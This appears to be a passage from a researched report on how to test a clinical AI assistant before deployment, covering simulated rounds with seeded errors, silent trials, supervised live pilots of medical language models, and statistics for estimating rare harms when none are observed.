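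Researchers can also use seeded errors to test a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a traffic light and an accuracy score for each suggestion, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The light may work less well in practice, because other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has planted but may share the mistakes that a language model makes unprompted. The same worry about circularity arose in the UK's AI Airlock.

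### Errors the systems made themselves

Some experiments leave the AI's own mistakes in place. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They gave 46 physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

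The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the assistant was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in its sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where the sources seemed to support the wrong answer.

The number of decisions is small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may also be more willing to see support for it. Even so, the pattern is worrying for the ward-round assistant, because many developers would add links to dosing guidelines as a safety feature, and a real guideline can make a wrong dose look well supported.

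Doctors can also improve on weak advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on six difficult sepsis decisions. The AI system had outperformed the original doctors overall on 6,928 past patients but did significantly worse on complex cases like those in the experiment. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Physicians shown less prescriptive advice did so in only 42.9%. The researchers suspect that a plain recommendation, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider.

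### Whether assistance helps overall

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early randomised trial with disappointing results, compared 50 physicians making diagnoses with and without a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the account in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so access to a good system did not mean that doctors used it well.

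A later trial found that AI help improved cardiologists' assessments. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the real records of 107 past Stanford patients with a suspected inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a medical system that Google built on its Gemini model, and one without. Three subspecialists, who did not know which assessments were assisted, found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

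In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. This figure includes only the hallucinations they noticed. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that no report mentioned, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked about it.

AMIE also concluded that two measurements of a patient's heart function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. Both were correct, as the patient had received a treatment between the tests, but AMIE had not been given the dates. If records lose their time stamps when copied into a technical sandbox, the ward-round assistant may give bad advice in the simulation that it would not give on the ward, or the reverse.

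### Simulated tumour boards

A tumour board, a regular meeting at which specialists agree on treatment for patients with cancer, is a natural setting for a simulated round. In *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models*, a board with members from six specialties, including surgery, radiology and pathology, discussed 25 simulated patients with head and neck tumours. The researchers gave the same cases to ChatGPT-4o and to Llama 3, which ran on local computers so that patient data would not have to leave the hospital. ChatGPT's answers agreed with the board's in 21 cases and Llama's in 23.

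The board reached its decisions without the AI, so the study measures agreement between the models and the board, not how specialists respond to AI advice. Four members judged afterwards whether the models' suggestions could have influenced the board, but people are not very good at predicting what would have changed their minds. Measuring agreement also treats the board's decisions as the standard, so Llama's two disagreements with the board were not necessarily errors.

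*The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed this problem by comparing language models with the boards of 21 sarcoma centres, so that no single board set the standard. Another group has since moved beyond simulation by showing models' recommendations to a working head and neck board after it had decided on each of 17 real patients.

### Simulated patients and simulated hospitals

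Conversations with simulated patients are a suitable test for systems that will talk to real ones. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), the AI and 17 practising audiologists interviewed the same language model, which played 58 patients with hearing problems. Audiologists who did not know which consultations were the AI's rated them higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale. The human audiologists failed to make an appropriate referral in 17 cases, and the AI failed to do so in one.

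The AI had an advantage over the humans because its developers had refined it on 73 practice cases with the same patient simulator, scored against the same 21 criteria that the raters later used. The result is strong evidence that the system can conduct a thorough interview with a simulated patient, but no audiologist had to decide whether to follow its advice.

Simulated patients are a weak point. Real patients forget the names of their tablets, contradict themselves and leave things out because they are embarrassed. Few studies have measured how realistic simulated patients are, according to *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), which presented 44 of them to experts.

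Interviews expose a weakness that ordinary tests miss. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 468 cases twice, once with the full case and once with only the main complaint, so that the model had to ask for the rest. Accuracy was 12.75 percentage points lower on average when models had to ask, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. Newer models may lose less. The ward-round assistant reads whatever the record contains, so its task resembles the easier condition, and a developer who tests it only on complete charts will not learn how well it performs when a crucial fact is missing.

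Kozlova and colleagues built their benchmark from 254 simulated patients who reveal facts only when asked. Their company's system made the right diagnosis in 91.3% of cases, compared with 86.6% for a basic version of GPT-5. But the GPT-5 version averaged less than one exchange per patient, while the company's system averaged nearly twelve. The researchers say the result does not show readiness for real use. The systems' treatment scores were much lower, at 54.5% and 37.6%, and these matter more for an assistant that suggests medication.

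*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) involves doctors the least of these studies. In its simulated hospital, language models guide a patient from registration through a specialist consultation, tests and, for hard cases, a team meeting, and write up the record at each step. Most models struggled over this long route, inventing findings and losing important details. A similar simulation of a five-day stay could show whether an error on Monday is still in the ward-round assistant's summary on Thursday. It needs only computing time, so it makes sense to run it before asking busy doctors to give up an afternoon.

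### Dangerous advice on purpose

To study how doctors handle a dangerous AI suggestion on a working ward, a team has to wait for one to occur, and anyone who sees it coming has to step in. Planting one would be unethical, because the test would work only if some doctors might act on it. In a simulated round, the team can show all 16 doctors the same wrong dose of blood thinner for the same 78-year-old woman without putting a real patient at risk.

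The researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as adding the insistent nurse, removing the explanation or switching on the traffic light, and see whether more errors get through. In a real hospital, patients, staff and workload all vary at once. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a standardised experiment there is nearly impossible, and that researchers would need very large samples to compensate. A manufacturer can use the results to redesign a screen or to decide that juniors should use the tool only when a senior is available, a restriction Festor and colleagues suggest.

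### Where simulated rounds mislead

Simulated cases are simplified even when they come from real charts, because someone has selected them, cut them off at a sensible point and removed what seemed irrelevant. Many are simplified further. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, doctors read descriptions of scans instead of viewing the scans themselves. The Imperial doctors had a mannequin and working alarms, but each made only one decision per patient. They could not give a little fluid, wait an hour and look again, as they would in intensive care.

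Participants also know that someone is watching, and usually that the study is about AI, which in effect tells them to focus on the advice. The high share of seeded errors adds to their alertness, because a doctor who is paying attention soon becomes suspicious when a quarter or half of the suggestions are wrong. No hospital would keep an assistant that was wrong so often, and a good assistant's errors will be harder to spot because doctors do not expect them.

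The doctors in London were under no time pressure and spent about five minutes on each patient. On a ward round with twenty patients, a doctor may have less time and is interrupted by phone calls. Being watched and having time both probably make doctors look better at catching errors than they are. The lack of consequences may have the opposite effect, since a doctor who knows that the patient is a mannequin has less reason to check the laboratory results. The simulation alone can't show which effect is larger.

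A team can reduce some of these problems by setting a time limit, having a colleague interrupt with questions, and hiding one or two errors among many correct suggestions. It can also describe the session as a study of ward rounds, provided the ethics committee agrees and the team tells everyone the truth afterwards. Habit is much harder to simulate. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust, and the Imperial team began with one. A doctor who has worked with the ward-round assistant for six months will have seen thousands of good suggestions and may have stopped checking them.

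## What do silent trials and small live pilots add?

Silent trials and supervised live pilots test the ward-round assistant on patients who are on the ward today, which no simulated round can do.

### A silent trial, step by step

Before a silent trial, the team fixes the version of the assistant, including the language model and its instructions. Engineers give it read-only access to the hospital's live records. The assistant reads the record of every patient on the ward at eight each morning and saves its suggestions in a file that the ward's staff cannot open. The file also includes the time, the software version and a copy of the data behind each suggestion. If someone corrects a kidney value at noon, the copy lets the team tell whether a bad suggestion came from the assistant's reasoning or from the wrong number.

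The doctors do their round as usual. Some weeks later, two pharmacists compare the assistant's suggestions with the doctors' orders and with what happened to the patients. A difference does not show who was wrong, so the pharmacists judge both doses without knowing which came from the assistant. They also check a sample of cases where the doctor and the assistant agreed, because both may have overlooked the same thing. Joshi and colleagues recommend measuring an early outcome that tracks the important one. For a blood thinner, that could be a drug level outside the safe range, since few patients on one ward will bleed within a few weeks.

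The comparison works better for diagnosis than for treatment. If a hidden system flags a tumour, a later biopsy can show whether it was right. If the hidden assistant suggests a lower dose and the doctor keeps the higher one, the team sees only what the higher dose did, though it can argue from guidelines that the lower one would have been better.

Silent trials hide the model's output from doctors, which removes one source of confusion. When doctors act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of 18 studies (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), describes research showing that this effect can make a successful model appear to get worse.

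The team also has to decide what to do when the hidden file warns of a danger that the doctors have missed. It can seal the file until every patient has gone home. This keeps the suggestions from influencing care, but the team may later discover that the file held a warning about an overdose that killed someone. Or the team can ask a doctor who isn't treating these patients to read the most serious suggestions each day, check them against the record, and phone the ward if a danger is real and nobody has acted on it.

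A daily reader costs more, and after each call the trial is no longer silent for that patient. The team can limit the damage to its data by logging every call and counting the doctors' orders as they stood before it. For the ward-round assistant, the daily reader seems the better choice, because an overdose of a blood thinner can kill within days and a phone call can prevent that death. A sealed file is easier to defend when routine care will soon reach the same finding.

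### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at seven NHS hospital trusts in England. The AI software looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray and can move suspicious images to the front of the queue for a radiologist's report. It already had CE marking, but each hospital must choose which findings should move an image forward. The researchers ran the trial to inform that choice.

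In June and July 2024 the software analysed 13,802 consecutive X-rays ordered by family doctors, with its output hidden from clinical staff. Because two months of ordinary X-rays contain few lung cancers, and doctors may need much longer to confirm them, the researchers also ran the software on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. They used the older images to measure how many cancers each choice of findings would catch, and the new ones to measure how many X-rays it would prioritise.

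| Findings that move an X-ray forward | Known cancers caught | Ordinary X-rays moved forward | X-rays to read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| All 41 of clinical significance | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |

The clinicians' choice caught 1,229 of the 1,282 cancers and would have moved about one in five ordinary X-rays up the queue. A radiology department can use the second figure to plan its staffing, and could not have got it from the cancer cases alone.

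The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Bramley and colleagues report that 99.95% of the X-rays left in the ordinary queue would be free of lung cancer, but they assumed that 1% of the 13,802 patients had it and did not check which ones did. On that assumption, software that flagged nothing would score 99%. The older X-rays came only from patients whose radiologist had noted an abnormality at the time, so the 95.9% does not cover cancers that radiologists overlook. The clinicians also chose their 32 findings with the help of the same images that the researchers then used to measure performance. Results at other hospitals will probably be somewhat worse.

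Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some X-rays they counted as false alarms may show undiagnosed cancers. They don't describe a way to follow up with those patients, and they anonymised the data before analysis, which would make follow-up harder. A second radiologist could have reviewed every image on which the software flagged a lung mass but the report didn't mention one. This would have taken little work and might have found a cancer months earlier.

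### What silent trials catch, and what they miss

A silent trial can also expose faults in the system itself. The kidney model in *The silent trial*, built to find obstructed kidneys in infants, at first did no better than chance on current patients. The researchers traced this to differences in the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on two further sets of silent data, about as good as its 0.90 on past data.

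Joshi and colleagues comment that reviewing the differences between the two patient groups beforehand could have saved time and resources. That is fair for the infants' ages, which a team can compare in an afternoon. A silent trial is more useful for finding differences that nobody thinks to compare.

According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a silent phase should also measure missing data, delays, and how often the system encounters patients it was not built for. On the imaginary ward, one patient has no recorded weight, a second came from another hospital with her kidney values on paper, and a third is on dialysis. The silent trial shows how often such patients turn up, whether the assistant guesses or declines to advise on them, and on how many mornings the laboratory connection failed.

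Some faults are too rare to appear in a few weeks, so the team should trigger them deliberately. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* lists stress tests, for example on images badly distorted by metal implants, as a condition for moving on from the silent stage. A similar test for the assistant could use a chart with two contradictory weights, or a note that belongs to another patient.

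The scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found that hospitals still have no agreed way to run silent trials. Tikhomirov explains in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures with no clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The project behind the 2025 paper by McCradden and colleagues is developing guidance, and McCradden would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. That seems reasonable once the guidance exists. Until then, a vendor can truthfully claim a successful silent trial after testing its software for two weeks and measuring only how often it crashed.

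Even a well-run silent trial cannot show how people would react to the output. It can show that the assistant would have raised nine alarms in one morning, but not whether the doctor would have stopped reading after the fourth. Bramley and colleagues rightly count the absence of automation bias among the method's safety advantages, but that absence also means a hospital cannot learn from a silent trial how much automation bias to expect.

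### How a supervised live pilot works

Suppose the assistant has passed its silent trial. Two consultants on one ward are trained on what it can and cannot do, then see its suggestions on their morning round for six weeks. Other doctors on the ward have no access to it.

A pharmacist checks every suggestion that a consultant accepts before the order reaches a nurse. The check is useful only if the pharmacist starts from the patient's record, because a pharmacist who reads only the suggestion may find it as convincing as the consultant did. The pharmacist also needs the authority to hold an order back.

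The team writes its stopping rules before enrolling the first patient. It might pause the pilot if the assistant mixes up two patients' records even once, or if a wrong dose gets past both the consultant and the pharmacist, even if the patient comes to no harm. Someone outside the development team should decide whether to restart it.

The incident log records each wrong suggestion, the data behind it, the software version, who noticed the error and what happened to the patient. It should include errors that someone caught in time, because a small pilot will produce many more of those than injuries. Busy consultants forget to fill in forms, so the software should also record automatically which suggestions they accepted, changed or ignored.

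DECIDE-AI, the 2022 reporting guideline for such early live studies, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should report, among other things, the intended use, how users learned to work with the system, any changes to it during the study, its errors and malfunctions, and how often users disagreed with it. DECIDE-AI covers only reporting, so a team can complete every item and still have run a pilot without a sensible stopping rule, although readers can then see that the rule was missing.

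### One week with 22 radiologists in Bonn

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at University Hospital Bonn. For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, could use a language model in their daily work. The model, DeepSeek-R1, ran on a server inside the hospital with no internet connection, so the radiologists were allowed to enter reports that identified patients.

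They had ten ready-made prompts, for tasks ranging from correcting grammar to drafting a report's conclusion, and used them when they saw fit. Afterwards they rated each prompt and stated whether they had seen a critical error, meaning a hallucination, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if left uncorrected.

The model did worst at drafting conclusions. Three of the 16 radiologists who tried this saw at least one critical error, and two of those three saw several. Two of 18 saw critical errors when the model suggested corrections to a report, one of nine when it proposed diagnostic codes, and one of five when it put a CT report into a standard structure. Nobody reported critical errors with the other six prompts.

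Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks an existing text than when it has to produce new content. This is plausible and a useful hint for designing a pilot, but the evidence for the safer tasks comes from very few users. Translation had the highest quality rating, 9.5 out of 10, and no reports of critical errors, but only two people had used it. The survey also counted the radiologists who had seen an error, not the outputs that contained one, so nobody can calculate an error rate per report.

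The radiologists who used the model also checked its output for errors, so the results omit any errors they missed, which are the ones that reach patients. Nowak and colleagues name the lack of an independent expert panel as a limitation. Checking also took time. For instance, radiologists saw high potential in automatic diagnostic codes but found that verifying them saved little time over looking them up.

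The technical part of the pilot succeeded. The system stayed stable, and the monitoring software detected no outside connections, but the system never handled more than two requests at once. The system is now a permanent service for the hospital's more than 10,000 employees.

### A tumour board in Mainz

A head and neck tumour board at the University Medical Center in Mainz tested two language models on 17 real patients (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*). The models, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, are both small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. They received the information the clinic had sent to the board and wrote a treatment recommendation for each patient.

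The board met as usual, without knowing in advance which cases the models had processed. It saw the two recommendations for a patient only after it had made its own decision. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model's output contained a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

This happened once, when Gemma pointed out an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added the missing examination to its recommendation. Otherwise the models were a poor guide to treatment. Gemma put the board's preferred therapy first in six of the 17 cases, and gpt-oss did so in seven. gpt-oss gave no clear treatment recommendation in seven cases and asked for more tests. Both models sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents or mistook a biopsy for an operation to remove the tumour.

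Board members also judged whether following each recommendation could harm the patient. They thought it could in 25 of 93 ratings for gemma and 14 of 83 for gpt-oss. Gemma produced the one useful catch but also the larger share of potentially harmful advice. A hospital that considered only the catch would get the wrong impression of gemma. So would one that considered only the harmful advice, since this board was well placed to ignore it.

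Having the board form an opinion before it saw the models' advice protected the patients well, but it also meant the study could not measure whether the board would have followed dangerous advice if it had come first. Buhr and colleagues also mention that doctors may be reluctant to reopen a decision they have just made, so the single change in 17 cases could underestimate what the models had to offer.

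The pilot did test a realistic way of using such models. Preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including the usual check that the file was complete, and discussing the output took a few more. Buhr and colleagues see the most promise in the least ambitious use, having a model check before the meeting whether an examination or document is missing.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Outside the EU, researchers have tested language models on more patients and in more direct roles. AMIE, the Google system that helped cardiologists in an earlier simulation, has interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE by text between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their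 symptoms and named possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen. They had to step in if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat badly distressed the patient, if AMIE's part in it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient wanted to stop. Right after the chat, the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. After the first ten patients, the team stopped recruiting until it had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts.

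No supervisor had to stop a chat, but on three occasions the supervisor spoke to the patient. One was about a wrong date for an operation. The other two concerned emergencies. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a dangerous condition, and in the other, explained when to seek emergency care. "Zero safety stops" is accurate, but a service without supervisors would have had to handle those two conversations alone.

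AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice matched the final diagnosis in 55. The researchers took the final diagnosis from patients' charts eight weeks later. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed it. Those diagnoses depended on the judgement of clinicians, many of whom had probably read AMIE's list before the visit, so some of the agreement may be due to AMIE's influence on them.

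In a silent part of the study, AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which neither patients nor clinicians saw. Doctors later compared these plans with the clinicians' own, without knowing their source. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cheaper. The ward-round assistant's developers could likewise show suggestions for one group of drugs and log the rest unseen.

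The study also had problems that actors playing patients would probably not have caused. Five people could not finish because the system failed. Two others had to leave because their real concerns, pregnancy and mental health, were not the ones listed on their appointments and were outside the study's scope. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had time to look at AMIE's summary. After 50 patients, the system had become so slow that the team replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results therefore describe two systems with roughly 50 patients each. Such a quick switch would probably not have been allowed in an EU clinical investigation.

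The clinic's triage staff had already ruled out emergencies, and participants had to have a computer and speak English as their main language. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether talking to AMIE helped patients. Brodeur and colleagues present this careful study as a test of feasibility.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

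Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has the strongest evidence of these projects because it randomised clinicians twice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice that the officer may open, and red for a serious problem, which the officer must acknowledge before going on.

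Penda started small in 2024 with an earlier version of its tool that gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its advice when it was correct.

Penda next tested the new version at 15 clinics from January to April 2025, giving it to a random half of the clinicians. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, logging the alerts they would have seen (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

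In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left the problem unresolved almost as often as the shadow group, who saw no alerts. Only this comparison showed how little the alerts were changing. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so bad advice did not explain the result. Staff who sat in on consultations found that one reason was that the answers came too late. The system had slowed down because so many requests arrived at once, and engineers had to rebuild it to respond in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also typed up their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy.

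Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a champion at each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. After that, clinicians with AI Consult resolved more of the red alerts. Doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the whole study of nearly 40,000, without knowing which group each visit came from. By their ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

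Those doctors could only rate what was in the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

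In March 2025, PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced a larger, randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients' health. Enrolment began four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in the summer of 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

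AI Consult had no clear effect on treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably differ in direction because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics.

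There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. An expert panel read 1,000 red alerts and found 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their decision was justified in only 284. In the simulations with seeded errors, doctors accepted too much bad advice. In Nairobi, the more common problem seems to have been that officers did not fully follow sound advice. A hospital would want to know which problem it has before making alerts more or less prominent.

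The panel rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult as better, in agreement with the earlier study. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, suggests that better decisions may change few outcomes because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Cases where an alert makes a large difference are uncommon. A clinical officer told a reporter for WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool helped her to refer an infant whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. One such case would barely affect the result of a trial that counts treatment failures among thousands of people with fevers and coughs.

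Both Penda studies were more like live deployment than a small pilot. Dozens of officers used the tool in ordinary consultations, and nobody checked each output before it appeared, so Penda could measure patients' outcomes against a control group. The teams in Bonn, Mainz and Boston could not.

### Purpose limits and approvals

Each team kept its system's role narrow, and each obtained a different set of approvals.

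| Study | Limit on purpose | Approvals and consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nowak and colleagues, Bonn | Text support for radiologists, with no autonomous clinical decisions | Ethics board; hospital management; data protection, information security and compliance officers; works council |
| Buhr and colleagues, Mainz | Second look at a decision the board had already made | Ethics committee of the state medical association; patients' informed consent |
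| Brodeur and colleagues, Boston | Interview before a visit, with possible diagnoses for discussion | Hospital's research ethics board; patients' written consent |
| Korom and colleagues, Nairobi | Check on the officer's own notes, with the final decision left to the officer | Kenyan ethics committee; national research licence; health ministry, digital health agency and county; patients' general consent to use of their data |

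Some of the conditions in Bonn protect staff and patients but make errors harder to investigate. The data protection officer required the hospital to delete chats after at most 30 days, and the works council ruled out monitoring employees through usage statistics. If a wrong conclusion comes to light two months later, the chat that produced it will be gone. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs for at least six months.

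Neither German team mentions an application to the device authority or describes its system as a medical device. Most of the ten Bonn prompts fit the label of text support, but those that classify a finding under a radiology guideline and recommend what to do next fit it less well, because they inform a decision about a patient. In Mainz, the models proposed treatment for real patients, and one proposal changed a recommendation. Whether the MDR's rules for clinical investigations applied depends on details that neither paper discusses, such as who counts as the manufacturer when a hospital adds its own instructions to a general model. A hospital that wants to copy either design should ask the device authority rather than rely on another hospital's ethics approval.

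## How much can a pilot say about rare harm?

A small live pilot of the ward-round assistant will probably end with no patient harmed, even if the assistant is fairly dangerous. If doctors used it for 200 patients and its advice harmed one patient in 200 on average, more than a third of such pilots would still finish without harm. A harm-free pilot is still some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much.

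### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one use harms the patient, where a use means one patient whose doctor sees the assistant's suggestions on a round. If uses are independent, the chance of n uses without harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a pilot of n uses would have a 5% chance of being harm-free, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

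*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

For 200 uses without harm, the limit is 1.5%. If hospitals then used the assistant 50,000 times a year, the pilot's results would be compatible with up to 750 harmed patients a year.

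| Harm-free uses | 95% upper limit | Harms a year at that limit, with 50,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 750 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harm-free uses. Two consultants who each see 20 patients a day would need about three years to reach that number, but the AI Act's real-world testing procedure allows one year at most. If one harm occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the team needs about 47,000 uses.

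The limit is a worst case. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when nothing has gone wrong. For 200 uses that is 0.2%, or 100 harms a year, compared with 750 at the limit. They apply the formula to a hospital where about 2 in 500 feeding tubes had led to a serious complication. The hospital then had a radiologist check each tube's position, and the next 125 insertions caused no serious complications. The rule of three gives a limit of 2.4%, which is above the old rate of 0.4%. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they take as a sign of improvement. That conclusion is too generous, because the hospital would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no serious complications in 125 insertions even if the check had changed nothing.

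Another way to avoid excessive pessimism is to start from existing knowledge of the risk and update it with the pilot's result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this Bayesian approach and argues that it is better to be candid than conservative. The approach suits a new version of a familiar drug, but there is little earlier knowledge about a new language model, and the manufacturer might choose the starting estimate.

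The limit is also much higher for any subgroup. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to age and sex groups separately, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 40 of the 200 patients had failing kidneys, the limit for them is 7.5%, and a wrong dose of blood thinner is most dangerous for these patients.

### Looking for harm, and finding none

The rule assumes that the team would have noticed every harm. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

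Penda Health's first randomised study in Kenya shows why the first question matters. Korom and colleagues report that patient safety reports from 39,849 visits contained no case of the AI tool's advice actively causing harm. The tool was switched on in roughly half of those visits, so the upper limit on the harm rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. But if staff reported only one harm in ten, the limit is ten times as high, or up to 75 harms a year at 50,000 uses a year.

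The later Kenyan trial checked for harm more closely, and its reviewers linked no serious event to the tool among the 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had it. That puts the upper limit on the rate of such events at about 6 in 10,000, before any correction for officers who saw many patients each. Comparing the two groups avoids having to judge what caused each event, but it leaves even more uncertainty. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were hospitalised, compared with 17 in the other group, and the odds could plausibly have been anything from 70% lower to 94% higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the assistance was safe, but the data support only the weaker claim that there was no sign of harm. To have a good chance of detecting a 50% rise in events this rare, a trial would need more than 20,000 patients in each group.

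### Ten doctors are not 200 doctors

In a pilot, a few doctors use the assistant repeatedly. How carefully each doctor checks doses affects the safety of all their patients, so twenty uses by one doctor provide less information than single uses by twenty doctors.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation coefficient, ρ, which is the variation between doctors divided by the total variation. It runs from 0 (patients of the same doctor are no more alike than patients of different doctors) to 1 (patients of the same doctor all have the same result). *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) gives the design effect as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of patients per doctor. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

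If ten doctors each use the assistant for 20 patients and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95. The 200 uses then count as about 103 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to about 2.9%. With two consultants and 100 patients each, the design effect is 5.95, the effective sample is about 34, and the limit is close to 9%.

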